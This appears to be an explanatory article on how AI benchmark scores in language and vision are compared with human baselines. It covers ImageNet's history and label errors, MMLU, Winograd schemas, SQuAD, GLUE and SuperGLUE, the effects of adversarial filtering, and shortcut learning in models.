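# Progress of AI on language and vision benchmarks compared with human performance

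## How scores are compared with human performance

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so the results of different systems can be compared. Language benchmarks consist of questions in text. Vision benchmarks test image classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed list of categories, and vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, as current chatbots do.

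Since 2012, researchers in language and vision have compared model scores with human ones. Models now score above experts on many text exams, but they still trail people on visual tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 25 vision-language models solved 53.6% of tasks on which twenty people scored 93.1%. Both scores depend on choices that the test's builders made.

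### From answers to a score

The simplest score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a text exam scored this way. It has 15,908 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The model reads up to five solved examples and then a new question. The researchers count whichever letter the model rates most probable, A, B, C or D, as its answer. The chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing, is 25%.

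ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, is the standard benchmark for image classifiers. Top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first choice, while top-5 accuracy accepts the right category among five guesses, so a system's top-5 score is always at least as high as its top-1 score.

Free-form answers need a judge, which is now usually another model. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the judge checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the answer counts only if it meets all of them. Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of visual perception, counts a question as solved if any of three attempts is right, which is more lenient than allowing only one. Chance level is harder to estimate for free-form answers, but it is usually low. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures and videos from their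 best model, it still scored 6.6%, with its lucky guesses concentrated on questions with two possible answers.

### Whose performance counts as human

A human baseline is the score of a specific group of people on a benchmark under specific conditions. People who quote the score often leave out the conditions.

The best-known human baseline in computer vision, a top-5 error of 5.1% on ImageNet, came from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes two annotators. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of that year, had a higher error rate than the first annotator on the same images (6.8%) and about half the second annotator's rate on the other set (5.8%). *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported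 the first classifier to beat the 5.1% figure, also warns that the result does not show that machine vision outperforms human vision in general.

Language researchers mostly measured human performance using crowds of workers hired online. For six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the builders took 100 test questions, had five workers answer each one and scored the majority answer. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) identifies many problems with these human baselines. Models answered the whole test, while people answered only a sample, in the worst case 3% of it. Where the builders disclosed workers' pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. A majority vote probably raises the human score above what one worker would get, and low pay probably lowers it, but the net effect is unknown.

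On MMLU, crowd workers without specialist training scored 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, because no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th-percentile score of real test-takers where they could find it (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and made "an educated guess" for the other subjects. A year later *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the language model Gopher, listed the same 89.8% as "Average human expert performance", although the exam scores behind it were 95th-percentile scores, not averages.

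The ambiguity remains even when experts take the test. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams of mathematicians and strong students spent four and a half hours on 23 problems from a very hard mathematics benchmark. The average team solved 19%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, which is above the team average but well below the combined score.

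The gap between average and best human performance is much wider among ordinary people. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 crowd workers on the ARC benchmark, a set of puzzles on coloured grids. On the public evaluation puzzles, the average success rate was 47.8% on the first attempt and 64.2% within three. Yet for 98.8% of those puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried it succeeded. The claim that humans can solve a puzzle therefore needs a different baseline from the claim that a typical human can.

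Newer visual tests tend to select questions that people can answer. Humanity's Sixth Sense started with 3,466 draft tasks and kept the 522 that passed three rounds of review with unanimous agreement on the answer. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three annotators independently answered it correctly, so the human score on their test is 100% by construction. This selection is a good way to show that people can do the tasks, but it does not estimate how well people would do on unfiltered visual questions.

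Other baselines come from people who were easy to recruit. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, used thirty adults and describes them as a convenience sample that does not estimate the population's ability. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) used ten graduate students and gave each one questions in their strong subjects, so its baseline is closer to expert performance than to the average. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, says developers should report how many people took the test, how they were recruited and how their conditions differed from the model's. Declerck and colleagues found that language benchmarks often omit such details.

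### The share of the gap closed

A raw score ignores both guessing and human performance. The share of the gap closed takes account of both:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{model score} - \text{chance level}}{\text{human baseline} - \text{chance level}}$$

GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU. Chance is 25% and the expert estimate is 89.8%, so GPT-3 had closed 18.9/64.8, or 29%, of the gap between them. Dividing its raw score by the expert estimate would give 49%, but the same calculation would give random guessing 28%.

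The choice of baseline matters even more. Against the crowd workers' 34.5%, GPT-3's share is 18.9/9.5, or 199%. The same answers put the model less than a third of the way to human performance under one baseline and about twice as far as required under the other, so a share means almost nothing unless its baseline is stated.

The measure can also miss improvement among weaker models when a test is too hard for them. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored between 24.9% and 26.0% on MMLU, which is about chance. On easier language tests, Hendrycks and colleagues saw fairly steady gains across the same sizes.

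The share of the gap with human performance that a model has closed rises linearly with its score, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts the same as a gain from 50% to 55%. But the first gain halves the model's errors, while the second removes only a tenth of them. For strong models, the error rate is therefore usually more informative, provided the remaining errors are the model's and not mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that goes from 90% to 95% may have eliminated all of its real mistakes.

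### Saturation and stagnation

Every benchmark therefore has a ceiling, the highest score achievable in practice given its wrong or ambiguous answers, and it can be well below 100%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were incorrect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted.

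When the best scores on a benchmark plateau, the cause can be saturation or stagnation. In saturation, the best systems score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them. In stagnation, scores stop improving well below both the ceiling and the human baseline.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, draw a similar line and try to measure saturation. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ on a test of $n$ questions and compare the difference with the noise to be expected:

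$$\text{index} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The formula divides by $\sqrt{n}$, where the textbook version divides by $n$, to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the results. An index near 1 means the top five are effectively tied. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

The index does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. On a test of 10,000 questions, top scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.82, while scores of 50% and 48% give 0.92, because scores near 50% are noisier. The formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test on which five models are stuck at 50% looks at least as saturated as one on which five models have nearly perfect scores. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the two states are often hard to distinguish in practice.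 The 29 are best read as benchmarks that no longer separate the top models, for whatever reason.

Distinguishing a model's limits from a benchmark's flaws takes evidence from outside the leaderboard, such as an audit of the answers that models get wrong. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the benchmark. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and all 32 together solved 46%, with each doubling of the runs adding less than the last. Errors were later found in 42% of the problems, so the apparent limit may have been partly due to the test rather than the model. Akhtar and colleagues recount a similar case in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, where OpenAI found that many frequently failed tasks had checks that rejected working solutions.

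*MathArena* (2025) tests models on newly released mathematics competitions, which cannot have been in their training data, and compares the results with those of the human contestants. If a model does as well on new questions as on older ones of the same kind, its ability is probably real. If it does worse, either familiarity with the old questions raised its earlier score or the new questions are harder, and someone has to check which.

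Later scores can also show that a plateau was not a ceiling, when a new generation of models surpasses it. This is the most convincing kind of evidence, but it is not available while scores are still flat.

### Selection against models

Once models do well on a benchmark, builders often make a harder one by keeping the items that current models fail. Selecting items this way widens the measured gap between models and people, even where no real gap exists.

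Building a benchmark from questions that a model missed can create a gap between the model and people who were equally accurate on the original questions. Suppose a model and a group of people each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the benchmark's builder keeps only the 100 questions that the model missed, the model scores zero on them and the people still score 90%. Other models' scores fall too, to the extent that they make the same mistakes as the model used for filtering. If the builder also discards every question that people missed, the human score rises to 100%.

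In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which is not far above chance. Questions on which human annotators disagreed were overrepresented among those that remained, and scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model.

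Some images that seem hard for vision models are simply mislabelled. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Haolin Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and examined the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from human relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% for the whole set. Selecting the images that every classifier gets wrong therefore picks out both hard images and mislabelled ones, without distinguishing between them. Some images are still difficult when their labels are correct. Other models scored 22% on images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers missed, and 44% on the subset whose labels two independent relabelling efforts confirmed.

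Careful human checking can fix wrong labels. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a classifier got wrong and people then sorted by hand, had about 10% wrong labels in Guo's audit, no worse than ImageNet itself. But checking doesn't correct for choosing questions because models fail them. The questions in HumanSightBench first passed human checks, and then Su and colleagues removed those that models had already mastered. The best model's result of 65.6% therefore reflects genuine failures on questions that three people solved, but the model would presumably fail less often on everyday visual questions picked at random.

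### No common unit

Language and vision scores have no common unit. Five points on MMLU are not equivalent to five points on ImageNet, because the two benchmarks differ in the knowledge they require, the score expected from guessing, and the number of errors in their official answers. A claim that AI is "further along" in language than in vision therefore has to rest on an indirect comparison.

Comparisons usually use a human-relative score, such as the share of the gap to human performance that a model has closed. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) puts tests of many kinds on one chart with the human baseline at 100%. This is convenient, but it has every problem with baselines described above. For example, one test's baseline may come from a trained annotator and another's from a crowd.

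Progress can also be measured by how long models take to reach a benchmark's human baseline after its release. This avoids some of those problems but depends heavily on how hard the builders made the test at the start. Another method is to compare results with forecasts. If models beat forecasts in language but fall short in vision, or the reverse, the difference partly reflects the forecasters' judgment as well as the models' progress.

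The last option is to compare by task length. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Working time could provide the common unit that scores lack, but it suits work such as programming better than it suits perception. People categorise a natural scene in roughly 150 milliseconds, according to a figure from psychology cited by Guo and colleagues, so a visual task that the best model fails can take a person almost no time.

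## 2012 to 2021: Image recognition reaches its human baseline first, then language

Image classifiers passed the human baseline on ImageNet in February 2015. At that time, language systems scored little better than chance on a pronoun test that readers find easy, and language looked harder than image recognition. Between January 2018 and January 2021, language models passed the human baselines of four prominent benchmarks, each within two years of the benchmark's launch.

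### The ImageNet competition

Teams competed on ImageNet every year from 2010 to 2017. The organisers supplied about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training and 50,000 for validation, and kept the labels of another 100,000 test images secret. Systems had to sort the test images into the 1,000 categories, and the ranking went by top-5 error. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, give the winning error for each year:

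| 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 26% | 16% | 12% | 7% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The drop in 2012 came from a single team, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, whose paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes the network now known as AlexNet. Earlier winners had trained a simple classifier on features that engineers designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in small patches. AlexNet instead learned its features from the photographs. It was a convolutional neural network, in which each layer slides small filters across its input and records where each filter's pattern occurs. The next layer then detects patterns in that record.

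Convolutional networks already existed in the 1990s, but AlexNet was far larger, with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained it on graphics processors, which made the computation practical. Their contest entry had an error of 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training images, while the next team had 26.2%. Other teams switched to convolutional networks within a year, and the number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016.

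Teams improved their results by adding layers until extra layers stopped helping. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the February 2015 Microsoft paper that reported the first result below the human error rate, also described a 30-layer network with a top-5 error of 16.6%, worse than the 13.3% of a 14-layer network.

Ten months later, the same team explained the problem in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They compared an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one and found that the deeper network made more errors even on its own training images. That ruled out overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and then does badly on new ones. The 34-layer network could have been at least as good as the 18-layer one if 16 of its layers had passed their input on unchanged, so the training procedure was failing to find a solution that existed.

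The solution was to make "pass the input on unchanged" easy to learn. Suppose that a few consecutive layers ought to compute some function $H(x)$ of their input $x$. He and colleagues had these layers compute only the difference $F(x) = H(x) - x$, and added the input back through a shortcut connection that skips the layers:

$$y = F(x) + x$$

To pass the input through unchanged, the layers now only have to output zero, which training can achieve by shrinking their weights. The basic shortcut adds no parameters. With shortcuts, the top-1 error of the 34-layer network fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, while that of the 18-layer network barely changed. These residual networks could be trained with 152 layers, and a group of them won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

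Later gains were smaller. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) describes the last winning entry, which combined several networks to reach a top-5 error of 2.251%. ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017), the page for a workshop that July, announced that the competition was ending. Researchers kept using the images, mainly with the stricter top-1 score.

### What the 5.1% figure measured

The 5.1% human error rate comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, the better of the two annotators. He writes that the job took "a lot of learning about dog breeds". His labelling tool showed 13 example photographs beside each category name.

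Most human errors on ImageNet came from confusing similar categories, such as the 120 breeds of dog, or from not realising that the right category was on the list. Neither mistake means the person failed to see what was in the picture. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* gives the examples of a coucal, a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper, which most people would recognise as a bird, a dog and a flower without being able to name the species or breed. A classifier trained on more than a thousand labelled photographs per category has a large advantage on such questions.

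In February 2015, Microsoft reported an error of 4.94% and announced that its system had surpassed people for the first time at classifying the objects in the challenge. The evidence for this was thin. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, and the human figure came from only 1,500 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's figure came from six networks combined, and the best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, slightly worse than the human. It would be fair to call the result a tie between one practised person and six combined networks.

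The tie ended in December, when the residual networks' error rate of 3.57% was clearly below the human figure. The 2017 winner also beat Karpathy's own optimistic estimate of about 3% for a person who avoided careless errors, so classifiers did overtake a well-trained person on this task.

Image classifiers had overtaken untrained people earlier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people without special training or a time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%, so AlexNet was already ahead of the typical participant in 2012. Five acquaintances are a poor sample, but the result suggests that the date AI reached "human level" can vary considerably depending on which people it is compared with.

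Calling the result "superhuman" also overstated what the task could show. Sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories is a small part of vision, and one where memorising the list helps. The Microsoft system made no top-5 errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants. The Microsoft researchers wrote that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects in cases that are trivial for people.

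### Why language looked harder

The best-known language challenge of the period used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010. In a standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase.

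The pairing makes simple tricks ineffective. A program receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and has to pick between two possible referents. A rule that ignores the changing word, such as "choose the nearest noun", gives the same answer for both versions, so it is right half the time. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history co-written by some of the people who built the test, reports that people score around 95%.

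Levesque and his collaborators expected that a program would need common sense to do well, such as knowing that large things do not fit into small containers. Schemas were harder to write than they expected. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and the usual test set has only 273 sentences.

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted the qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, which came before the schemas themselves. The best system got 58% right, and most of the others did no better than chance. The builders had typically given their systems the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, which didn't help with new ones.

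Greco, Polonioli and Tagliabue (2019), in *Less (Data) Is More*, took slower progress on language as a sign that deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, was much less suited to language than to vision. They argued for methods that learn from a few examples. Their evidence was a plot of ImageNet errors from 2011 to 2014 beside Winograd errors from 2014 to 2017. ImageNet errors fell to the human level of about 5% in four years, while Winograd errors did not come close to human level.

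The chart compares two very different tests, though it is a good record of what some researchers believed. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5% on ImageNet and 50% on Winograd schemas. By 2011, the first year on the chart, the ImageNet winner had already closed 78% of the gap between random guessing and the human baseline. ImageNet came with more than a million labelled training examples, while the Winograd set deliberately came with none. Kocijan and colleagues explain that it was meant to test programs that could already resolve pronouns, so there was no point in training a program on schemas. This difference in training data could explain much of the gap between the two tests on the chart, regardless of whether seeing is easier than reading.

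Greco and colleagues also cited machine translation, where the best English-to-German system scored 28.4 out of 100. They wrote that people score above 75 but gave no source for that figure. BLEU, the usual score for translation, counts the short sequences of words that a translation shares with a reference version, so it penalises correct translations that use different words, including those written by people. The gap between 28.4 and 75 therefore doesn't measure the faults of machine translation in 2017, although there were many.

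The score of 28.4 came from the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer, a type of neural network in which every word's representation draws directly on those of the other words in the text. The models that passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE were transformers.

### Pretraining on raw text

Until 2018, most language systems learned a task mainly from labelled examples of that task. Labels were expensive, and training a system to answer questions about Wikipedia did little to help it work out what a pronoun referred to. Pretraining let a model learn first from ordinary text, which needs no labels, and then from a smaller set of labelled examples.

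BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018, made the approach standard. They pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The training procedure selected 15% of the word pieces (words or parts of words), hid most of them, and adjusted the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. Good predictions require grammar and some knowledge of the world. In the sentence about the trophy, for example, "large" and "small" are both grammatical, but which one fits depends on what the rest of the text describes. For each new task, researchers then added a small output layer and continued training on that task's labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning.

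This method let one pretrained network serve many tasks. BERT raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language tests described below, by 7.7 points to 80.5. In 2019 a team at Facebook trained BERT's basic design for longer on about ten times as much text, and the resulting model, RoBERTa, scored 88.5. Much of the improvement therefore came from more training.

Winograd schemas remained difficult for a few months longer. GLUE included a version of them in which the system had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the first BERT-based systems did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. This was partly because of the format. Kocijan and colleagues report that models did much better once researchers turned the examples back into a choice between two referents. In May 2019 a pretrained model reached 72.5% on the 273 original sentences,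 and in November another reached 90.1%. In six months, models went from closing 50% of the gap between chance and human accuracy to closing 89%, although the better model still made about twice as many errors as people.

The November system, a pretrained model, scored 90.1% after its builders fine-tuned it on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar sentences written by crowd workers. The original designers had not intended systems to have this advantage. On WinoGrande's own test questions, which the builders had filtered to remove easy cases, the system scored 79.1%, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020).

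*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) collected results on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and found similar timing. Image classification improved continuously from 2013. Language benchmarks improved only modestly until 2018, and their large gains clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. The survey measures each gain relative to the total improvement on that benchmark, so it shows when models improved quickly but not how close they were to human performance.

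### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Even before BERT, AI systems quickly reached the human baseline on one language benchmark, SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset). Rajpurkar and colleagues released it in June 2016 with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in the passage. The exact match score counts an answer only if it is identical to one that a crowd worker gave, apart from details such as punctuation. The F1 score gives partial credit for overlapping words.

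The researchers set the human baseline by scoring one crowd worker's answer to each question against the other workers' answers, so it measured agreement between workers. Their paper gives a human exact match of 77.0%, but the public leaderboard later listed 82.3%. Most mismatches were about where an answer should start and end, such as whether to include an unimportant phrase. A model trained on tens of thousands of questions can learn the workers' habits on such points. Systems passed 77.0% during 2017. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed 82.3%, and journalists reported that machines could now read better than people. The human F1 score of 91.2% stood until later that year, and BERT reached 93.2% in October.

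SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the passage, so systems also had to identify which questions to leave unanswered. A strong system that had scored 86% F1 on the first version scored 66% on the second. Human F1 was 89.5%, which a BERT-based system narrowly exceeded in March 2019.

GLUE, released in April 2018, averages scores over nine tasks, including judging grammaticality, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It had no human baseline until May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman reported in *Human vs. Muppet* that crowd workers averaged 87.1 after a short training. Models passed that score within weeks. XLNet, a pretrained model from Carnegie Mellon and Google, scored 88.4 in June, but exceeded the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks.

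By then a harder successor to GLUE was ready. SuperGLUE, released in May 2019, used tasks chosen to be within reach of educated English speakers but beyond current models, which mildly biased the selection against models. People averaged 89.8, and a BERT-based system scored 71.5. Google's T5 reached 88.9 that October, closing most of the gap in five months. Models passed the human average in January 2021, when Microsoft's DeBERTa and a Google system both scored just over 90.

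The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. In 2019, T5 scored well above people on two SuperGLUE reading tests, so its developers suspected that the scoring favoured machine-like answers. On the Winograd questions and a test of cause and effect, T5 scored lower than people, who got 100%. A model could therefore match the human average without matching people on the tasks they found easiest. Weaknesses in the human baselines, such as the small samples of questions people answered, also matter most when the model and human scores are less than a point apart.

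### Shortcuts behind the scores

Some high scores came from regularities in the tests that let models answer without the ability being tested. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed this for SQuAD by ending each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a question about a Super Bowl quarterback, the added sentence named a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl", and a model that had answered correctly switched to that name. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75% to 36%. People's accuracy also fell, but by far less. The models had apparently learned to find a sentence that shared words with the question and pick a name or number from it.

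BERT had a similar weakness. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen examined models trained on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI's training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually does follow. The researchers built a test called HANS in which this rule often fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT answered about 84% of ordinary MNLI questions correctly, but on the HANS cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

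A follow-up by McCoy, Min and Linzen, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, shows that copies of BERT can score almost the same on a benchmark yet learn different rules. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random choices in training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on HANS sentences that swap subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

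Later models depended less on these shortcuts. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu et al., 2020) found that pretrained models could learn the correct rule from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, did much better on HANS. But when counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Distracting sentences in SQuAD also misled larger pretrained models less often, though they still had some effect. The gains of 2018 to 2021 were therefore partly real improvements in handling language, but the benchmark scores alone overstate how large those improvements were.

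Winograd schemas also contained unintended clues, despite their careful design. Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations could settle 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A model can pick the roof just because people repair roofs much more often than trees. When Elazar and colleagues tightened the scoring and removed such clues, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. They tested models fine-tuned for the task, so their results don't show how well larger models that need no such training would do.

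Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge had failed as a test of common sense. Its designers had assumed that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, a machine would have to as well. Several colleagues had warned them in advance, including the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who predicted in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues' broader doubts about common sense concern the models of their day, but resolving these pronouns would not show that any model, old or new, has common sense.

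Systems can also take shortcuts on benchmarks that use images. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) describes early benchmarks of questions about photographs, on which systems soon rivalled people. Much of that success came from exploiting the distribution of answers. If the answer to most questions of the form "Is there a ... in the picture?" is "yes", a system can do well on them by always answering "yes". Models that never saw the pictures were surprisingly accurate. When researchers changed the distribution of answers between training and test, scores fell.

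### When models passed the baselines

The time from launch to human level is only a rough guide to the speed of progress, because benchmarks started at different distances from the human score and some human baselines were measured late. The ImageNet contest was four years old when its organisers published the 5.1% human error rate in September 2014, and a classifier beat it five months later. Models passed GLUE's human baseline within weeks of its publication. In both cases, researchers measured human performance when models were already close to it.

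| Benchmark | Launch | Human baseline | Baseline passed | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 5.1% top-5 error | February 2015 | About 5 years |
| Winograd schemas | 2010 | About 95% | Not by the end of 2019 (best result on the original set: 90.1%) | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% exact match | January 2018 | 19 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 average | June 2019 | 14 months |
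| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 89.5% F1 | March 2019 | 9 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 average | January 2021 | 20 months |

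## 2019 to 2022: Why ImageNet accuracy levelled off near 90 percent

Image classifiers kept improving on ImageNet, but more slowly, while language models were passing one human baseline after another. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists top-1 scores up to 2019, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) gives the later ones.

| Year | Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Error |
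|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.4% | 43.6% |
| 2014 | VGG-16 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram photographs | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 2021 | ViT-G/14 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0% | 9.0% |

The error rate halved between 2012 and 2015, nearly halved again by 2019, and then fell by less than a quarter over the next three years. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) put the best score of 2021 at 91% and the gain during 2022 at 0.1 points. Little seems to have changed since. Volkov and colleagues tested ten models in 2026, and the best, a 2024 classifier called EVA-02, scored 91.3%. They left out photographs that contain none of the 1,000 categories, so this score is not exactly comparable with those in the table. A classifier they did not test may also have done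 slightly better.

Audits of the images suggest that flawed labels account for most of the levelling off, because they keep better classifiers from scoring much higher. A slowdown in the classifiers themselves seems to explain less of it. Classifiers have weaknesses that people lack, but these appear mainly on photographs outside the original test.

### Faults in the labels

ImageNet's builders searched the internet for photographs of a category and then asked people whether that category was present in each one. Beyer and colleagues describe several problems with the resulting labels. Many photographs show several objects, but only the one the builders searched for counts as correct. People judged one category at a time, so they accepted labels that look wrong beside the alternatives, such as "quill" for a photograph of a feather boa. A few categories are also duplicates, such as "sunglass"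 and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation images to find out how much this mattered. Nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind, so they had models suggest labels. They chose six of 19 models, whose suggestions covered 97% of the labels that experts had chosen for a sample of 256 images. They kept the original label where every model agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged each suggestion, and a statistical model gave more weight to the more reliable workers. Under the new labels, called ReaL, any category in the picture counts as correct. The researchers dropped 3,163 images that were left without a label.

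ImageNet's own labels match the ReaL labels, a newer set of human judgments, 90.0% of the time. The best classifiers of 2019, Noisy Student and BiT-L, match them slightly more often, at just over 90.5%.

Gains on the original labels also began to bring smaller gains on the new ones. Each extra point of top-1 accuracy went with 0.86 points on the new labels among the weaker half of the classifiers, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Beyer and colleagues think some of the recent progress came from learning which of several correct answers ImageNet's builders had recorded. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official answer 29.9% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time. Some of that difference could come from a sensible preference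 for the most prominent object. Still, the best classifiers beat random picking across the 253 ambiguous categories as a group.

Other labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for them with a program that flags an image when a trained model rates a different label as much more likely. The program flagged 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and five crowd workers reviewed each one. In 2,916 cases, or 5.8% of the whole set, no majority of the workers supported the original label. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the images that the program did not flag.

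Text benchmarks also contain label errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated error rates of 1.1% to 3.9% in three text datasets and 0.15% to 10.1% in six image datasets. The rate seems to depend more on how carefully people built each dataset than on whether it contains text or images, though ImageNet had the third-highest rate of the ten datasets examined.

### The score of a perfect classifier

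The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, which found about 12% of labels wrong, makes it possible to estimate ImageNet's ceiling. Seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set instead of only the images that a program had flagged. The original label was correct for 28,685 images with one valid label and for 15,279 images with several. A classifier that only ever named things that were really in the picture could therefore score at most

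$$\frac{28{,}685 + 15{,}279}{50{,}000} = 87.9\%$$

and even that would require it to guess, every time, which of several correct labels the builders had recorded. Noisy Student passed this level in 2019. If the new labels are right, every classifier that scores 90% must be repeating some of ImageNet's mistakes.

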